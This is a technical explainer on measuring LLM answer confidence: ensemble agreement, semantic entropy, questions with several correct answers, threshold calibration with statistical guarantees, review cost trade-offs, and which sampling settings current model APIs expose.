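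The researchers also tested a version closer to self-evaluation, replacing the other companies' models with noisy copies of the target model. This sometimes helped, but the gains were smaller overall, so much of the benefit seems to come from the other models' independent training.

Using several models doesn't help with errors they share. Models trained on much of the same web text could all repeat a popular myth. This may be one reason for the small gain on TruthfulQA, though the researchers instead attribute the small gain to questions with several valid answers.

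### Different answers that are all good

In the exercise example from Heo and colleagues, "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" both follow the instruction. If five of ten runs return the first sentence and five return the second, semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as when five runs name Melbourne and five name Canberra. Ten identical sentences that break the instruction have an entropy of zero.

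Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured a similar effect on factual questions. Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who won a certain award between two dates. Widening the dates increases the number of correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge involved.

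Agreement can underestimate the quality of an answer when a question has more than one correct answer. In one example, a model gives 20 responses to a question about headache medicine, of which 6 name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Although 90% of the responses are correct, acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3 because 70% of the responses differ from it.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B. The first two columns of figures give average confidence on questions with one correct answer and on questions with six. The last two give the AUROC on questions with one correct answer and on a mixture of all four question types.

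| Score | Confidence, one answer | Confidence, six answers | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 51% | 36% | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 61% | 45% | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Perplexity | 78% | 71% | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| P(True) | 79% | 75% | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 92% | 0.584 | 0.558 |

Accuracy rose from 48% with one correct answer to 62% with six, but every confidence score in the table fell when it should have risen. Average confidence dropped much more for agreement and semantic entropy than for the single-response scores.

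But the single-response scores also got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Perplexity lost 0.071 of AUROC and P(True) lost 0.062, compared with 0.049 for agreement. Stated confidence lost only 0.026, but it was never far above chance. Perplexity has the same basic problem as agreement, because a model that can produce two good answers has to divide its probability between them. P(True) avoids that division because it scores an existing answer, but its average confidence still fell slightly while accuracy rose by 14 points.

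The problem was worse in larger models. Agreement-based confidence was lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one, by 15 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 6 points for the 8B version. The larger model could produce more of the correct answers and alternated between them. Both models were instruction-tuned, so this training does not always reduce a model's responses to a single answer.

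Wang and colleagues added up the sequence probabilities of all the sampled responses. If one good answer has a probability of 0.6 and another has 0.3, the total is 0.9. This gave an AUROC of 0.767 on the mixed questions, only slightly better than agreement. The total applies to the request as a whole, not to the answer delivered, and a confident error can still get a high total. For a blog post of several hundred words, every sequence probability would be close to zero, so the method suits only short answers.

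### Comparing requirements or claims

For open-ended instructions, software could check whether responses meet the same requirements instead of whether they have the same meaning. Suppose a user asks for a blog post about sleep with a title, at least 400 words and no commas. Ten posts may have little text in common, but if all ten have a title and enough words and only six avoid commas, the model is unreliable on the comma rule.

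The score should count how many responses pass, because ten posts that all contain commas would agree perfectly even if the prompt forbade commas. Arana and colleagues ran the closest test, on prompts with constraints, but they relied on a program to mark the responses.

For requirements that no program can check, such as a friendly tone, the model would have to mark its own responses. The near-chance results on IFEval suggest that its marks could be unreliable. Judging each requirement separately might be easier for the model than judging the whole instruction, but the result that used a program's marks doesn't show how well that would work.

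Comparing claims is better suited to informative text. Software splits the delivered response into statements and checks how many other responses support each one. If seven of ten articles on exercise mention stronger muscles, that claim's support is 0.7, even if the articles otherwise differ. Closeness centrality, a graph-based score developed for long-form text, was the strongest baseline in the MIT-led study when Mistral 7B was the target model. Its average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets was 0.64, compared with 0.62 for ordinary agreement and 0.72 for the five-model method. Most of those questions have a definite answer, so the result is weak evidence that the score works for open-ended instructions.

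Omissions are particularly hard to handle. A travel post that leaves out a beach doesn't contradict one that recommends it. Counting only contradictions would avoid penalising omissions, but *Generating with Confidence* found that useless answers often don't contradict one another either.

### Scoring the delivered response

Another remedy is to measure the model's confidence in the delivered response instead of comparing that response with new ones. Differences between good drafts no longer lower the score directly. Researchers have tested this with the single-response measures above, with mixed results. On self-consistent errors, P(True) kept an AUROC of 0.66 while semantic entropy fell below chance. On questions with several correct answers, P(True) and perplexity lost slightly more performance than agreement did.

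Wang and colleagues also tested showing the model several candidate answers before it judges its own. This raised the AUROC of P(True) on the mixed questions from 0.667 to 0.711, still below the 0.753 for agreement alone. Seeing the alternatives may help a model recognise that several answers are acceptable.

Averaging the delivered response's score over several prompts is another option, but Zollo and Zemel's robot experiments are weak evidence for open instructions.

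### Limiting ensembles to suitable tasks

It is better to use ensembles only when there is one correct answer, however long the explanation that leads to it. Limiting them to tasks with a short final answer, such as a calculation or a category, is simpler but not enough. Software can compare short answers reliably, and most of the successful results come from such tasks. However, the questions in MACE have short answers, and agreement still became less useful when several were correct.

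The MIT-led study supports this rule. The more the models tended to get the same questions right on a dataset, the better the extra disagreement between them predicted errors there, with a correlation of 0.72 across datasets. The extra disagreement was less useful for summaries, where many different versions can be valid. This evidence is indirect because the datasets also differ in other ways. A direct test would sort a realistic mix of requests by whether they have one correct answer, apply the ensemble only to those that do, and compare the results with applying it to every request.

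Self-consistent errors would remain even with a perfect sorting rule. Tan and colleagues found such errors on trivia and science questions with short, definite answers, where ensembles otherwise work well.

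## Testing a score and acting on it

The best score varies with the model and the task, so a developer has to test candidates before relying on one. The company that drafts replies to customers could run the test as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent requests and answer them with the model, prompt and settings that customers will get.
2. Have people mark each answer as good enough to send or not, without seeing any confidence scores.
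3. Compute every candidate score on those same answers, along with trivial baselines such as the number of tokens.
4. Split the requests into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together. Use one half to choose the temperature, the number of runs, the similarity measure and the threshold.
5. Compare the finished scores on the other half.

Without the split, a useless score can look good by chance. If a developer tries 20 unrelated scores, none better than guessing, on 100 answers of which 20 are bad, the best score will have an AUROC of about 0.64 on average.

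The comparison should be paired, because two scores often fail on the same requests. One way is to redraw the test requests at random with replacement, compute both AUROCs on the redrawn set, and record the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences gives a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC. A benchmark of 80 questions is too small for most such comparisons.

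### Length, graders and mixed requests

Response length has to be one of the baselines. Heo and colleagues found that wrong responses on IFEval were longer than correct ones for some kinds of requirement and shorter for others, so a score that mostly tracks length could do well on one mix of requests and badly on another. The developer can report the AUROC of the token count and also check whether a score still separates good answers from bad ones among responses of similar length.

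Length can also distort the labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* tested eight confidence scores with seven automatic methods of marking answers to questions. Length alone was competitive with the confidence scores when the marking used word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when a language model did the marking. The methods that used a language model also agreed best with human marks on 450 answers.

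Random marking errors do less damage. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked good that are really bad, and $b$ the share of those marked bad that are really good. If the errors have nothing to do with the score, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With 10% errors of each kind, a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.70 and one of 0.65 as 0.62, which leaves their order unchanged.

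Grading errors that depend on answer length can make a worthless score look useful. Suppose 400 of 500 short answers and 400 of 500 long answers are good. Shortness is unrelated to quality here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly fails 100 of the good long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.62.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) cites evidence that model judges can favour longer responses, responses in a particular position, and text with low perplexity. A bias towards low perplexity is a serious problem for tests of single-response scores, because it would make perplexity look like a better guide to quality than it is. Using the same model as judge and scorer adds another source of shared error. Before trusting a judge, the developer should have people mark a sample of the answers and check whether the judge's mistakes vary with length or with any of the candidate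 scores.

A score that only separates easy tasks from hard ones can also look good on mixed requests. Suppose half the requests are address changes, where 90% of the replies are good, and half are complaints, where 50% are good. Scoring replies by request type alone then gives an AUROC of 0.74. The developer should include this score as a baseline and compute each score's AUROC within each request type.

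Comparisons between models need similar care, because some models' mistakes are more obvious than others'. GPT-4 rated, from 0 to 9, how well the IFEval responses followed their instructions. The gap between correct and wrong responses was 1.11 points for LLaMA2-chat-13B and 0.54 for the 7B version. If the larger model has a higher AUROC, that may be because its errors are easier to spot.

### Choosing which answers to review

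Suppose the test half contains 1,000 requests, the model answered 200 of them badly, and the company can review at most 300 answers. Everything in this example is invented except the token prices.

| How the company picks 300 answers | Bad answers caught | Bad answers sent | Extra model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 140 | $0 |
| Highest mean token entropy | 105 | 95 | About $0 |
| Least agreement with five extra responses | 120 | 80 | $25 |

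The 700 unreviewed answers are still not safe to rely on with either score, because 11% of them are bad with the ensemble and 14% with entropy, compared with 20% with random selection.

The costs are based on GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) prices at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A response with 500 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs half a cent, so five extra responses to each of 1,000 requests cost $25. Repeating the same prompt could qualify for the cached-input price of $0.20 per million tokens, but the total would only fall to $20.50 because most of the cost is output. Entropy needs no extra responses because it uses probabilities that the service can return with the original response.

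The ensemble catches 15 more bad answers for $25, or $1.67 each. If a review costs $1, the same money would buy 25 more reviews. If one in four of the next answers in the entropy ranking is bad, those reviews would catch about six, so the ensemble is the better purchase. But a model that reasons at length might produce 4,000 output tokens per response, and five extra responses to each request would then cost $205. Spending that on 205 more reviews would catch more bad answers than the ensemble adds if at least 1 in 13 reviews found one.

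The ensemble's lead might also be luck. Suppose both scores caught 80 of the bad answers, only the ensemble caught another 40, and only entropy caught another 25. If the scores were equally good, each of the 65 answers caught by just one score would be equally likely to have been caught by either. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would then occur about 8% of the time. This calculation is known as McNemar's test. Even 1,000 labelled answers may therefore be too few to confirm a lead that looks clear in the table.

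### Running the ensemble only when the cheap score is in doubt

The company could save money by computing entropy for every answer and running the ensemble only on the middle of the range:

| Entropy | Answers | Bad answers | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 40 | Sends them |
| Middle | 400 | 80 | Runs the ensemble and reviews the 100 with least agreement |
| High | 200 | 80 | Reviews them all |

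If the 100 reviews in the middle group find 36 bad answers, the company catches 116 in total with the same 300 reviews. Running the ensemble on every request caught 120 but cost $25, while the two-stage design costs $10. On real data, the two-stage design might even catch more, because it uses two kinds of evidence.

The design can't catch the 40 bad answers with low entropy. The ensemble would probably miss some of these too, since a model that gives a wrong answer high probability tends to repeat it. The company can estimate how many bad answers get through by reviewing a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise send. It should choose the boundaries between the groups using the tuning half, like any other setting.

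### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that gives a 9% error rate on the tuning data could give 12% on new requests. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to account for this difference when a model judges which of two responses people would prefer. In that setting, an error is a verdict that differs from the human one, but the same calculation works for any answer that people can mark as good or bad.

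The developer first chooses the highest acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance of missing that target, $\delta$. Suppose $n$ labelled answers score above a threshold and $k$ of them are bad. The upper bound on the error rate is the largest rate at which a sample of $n$ would still contain $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$:

$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Binomial}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

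The software starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps, stopping before the bound exceeds $\alpha$. With both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, 18 errors among 200 accepted answers give a bound of about 12%, so the threshold fails even though the observed error rate is 9%. It would pass with 14 or fewer errors.

Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two chatbots. They used 500 labelled comparisons to set the thresholds and aimed for 85% agreement with people:

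| Rule | Comparisons judged | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4's verdict if its confidence is at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Use the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled data | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Use upper bounds and three models in turn | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The last rule starts with Mistral-7B, then uses GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, moving to the next model only if the current one's confidence is too low. GPT-4 judged only 17.5% of the accepted comparisons. These models are old, and newer ones would probably agree with people more often, but relying on a model's confidence without checking it against labelled data is still risky.

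The confidence score in this study comes from a prompt-based ensemble called simulated annotators. In its full form, each of five prompts contains five examples of one person's preferences. The software averages the model's probability for each verdict across the prompts and uses the higher average as the confidence. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the results were:

| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE |
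|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict, no examples | 0.642 | 0.217 |
| Five prompts, random preferences in the examples | 0.705 | 0.113 |
| Five prompts, real people's preferences | 0.723 | 0.095 |

Random preferences produced most of the improvement, so on this dataset adding and varying examples mattered more than imitating particular people. On a summarisation dataset, random preferences again produced most of the improvement in ECE, but they raised AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734, while real preferences raised it to 0.755. With five simulated annotators instead of one, the share of Chatbot Arena comparisons that were judged rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%, while the cost more than quadrupled.

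Badshah and colleagues use a smaller ensemble. They show the judge the two responses in both orders and average the probability that it prefers response A. If that probability is 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when A comes second, the average is 0.65. The entropy of the averaged preference is also 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69, whereas the first order alone would give 0.20. On MT-Bench with Qwen2.5-14B, this score had an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.704 for the probability from one order and 0.600 for simulated annotators. But this version of simulated annotators counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, and the ranking is coarse because five votes between two options can only produce majorities of 60%, 80% or 100%.

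SCOPE also sets its threshold differently. In the notation above, it picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n} \le \alpha$$

At a limit of 10%, SCOPE allows 19 errors among 200 accepted answers, while the rule from Jung and colleagues allows 14. SCOPE accepts more answers because its guarantee is weaker: the error rate stays below the limit on average over many possible calibration sets. A developer with only one calibration set may therefore get an error rate above the limit. On MT-Bench, SCOPE let Qwen2.5-7B judge 25% of the comparisons and Llama 3.1 70B judge 54%. Average error rates over 1,000 random splits were just under 10%, so many individual splits probably exceeded the limit.

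Even the average guarantee is less general than the paper states. Suppose 15% of verdicts are wrong and the score is unrelated to which ones. Any set of accepted verdicts will then have an expected error rate of 15%. But the rule will still accept some new verdicts if the ten calibration verdicts with the lowest uncertainty all happen to be right, which has a 20% chance. A developer should therefore confirm that the score is informative before using the rule.

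Both methods also assume that future requests resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on responses from some chatbots and tested them on responses from others, and they still met the target in more than 90% of trials. A new model, a new system prompt or a different mix of customers could have a larger effect, so each of these changes requires fresh labels. The guarantee covers only the overall error rate. A rate of 10% could mean 2% on address changes and 30% on complaints, so a company that cares about complaints needs a separate threshold for them.

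### Choosing the response that agrees most with the rest

Besides producing a score, an ensemble gives the developer several responses to choose from. When answers are too varied to count votes, software can pick the response with the highest total similarity to the others:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \sum_{j \ne i} s(y_i, y_j)$$

Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *A Self-Consistency-Based Reranking for Narrative Question Answering*, tried this on questions about story summaries. They generated five answers at a temperature of 0.7, compared their embeddings, and chose the one that agreed most with the rest. They measured quality with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare an answer with a reference answer:

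| Model | One answer | Most agreeing of five |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Base | 82.32 | 84.32 |
| FLAN-T5-Base, fine-tuned | 83.38 | 86.66 |
| FLAN-T5-Small | 81.73 | 82.79 |
| FLAN-T5-Small, fine-tuned | 82.75 | 84.45 |
| Pegasus-Large | 72.50 | 72.96 |
| Pegasus-Large, fine-tuned | 85.82 | 87.07 |

The abstract highlights a 14.57-point gain for Pegasus-Large, but 13.32 points of that came from fine-tuning. Choosing answers by agreement added 0.5 to 3.3 points. These gains may overstate the benefit, because the selection method and the quality measure both use embeddings and may both favour typical wording. Human ratings would be a better test. The models are also small and several generations old.

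On open-ended requests, this method favours the most typical response. If four of five travel posts about Hawaii follow the same predictable itinerary and the fifth is original and well written, the method will choose one of the four. It is more useful for questions with one right answer that a model can phrase in many ways.

Choosing a response this way also raises its agreement score, since the software picks the highest-scoring of five. A threshold set on ordinary responses would be too lenient. The developer should select responses to the labelled requests in the same way before setting the threshold.

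### What current interfaces allow

The restrictions on temperature and token probabilities extend beyond the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra support both only when reasoning effort is "none". A developer may therefore have to give up reasoning, and perhaps some answer quality, to compute entropy.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting temperature, top-p or top-k can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, developers using that model on Amazon's cloud service must leave temperature at 1 or unset.

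According to a blog post by Schmalbach about Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that contain these settings but ignore them. A developer could therefore believe that an ensemble uses five temperatures when all five samples use the same one. Users on Google's developer forum also report that recent Gemini models no longer return token probabilities. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* describes the problem on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

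Each row of the table adds to the methods in the rows above it.

| Access | Example | Single-response scores | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-6 Astra | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling, paraphrases and new system prompts, scored by counts, entailment or embeddings |
| Temperature | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No others | Several temperatures |
| Token probabilities | GPT-6 Sol without reasoning | Perplexity, variance within the response, P(True), approximate entropy | Averages of probabilities, probability-weighted semantic entropy |
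| Model weights | Llama 3.1 70B | Exact entropy, self-certainty, linear probes | Beam search, dropout, rescoring one response under several prompts |
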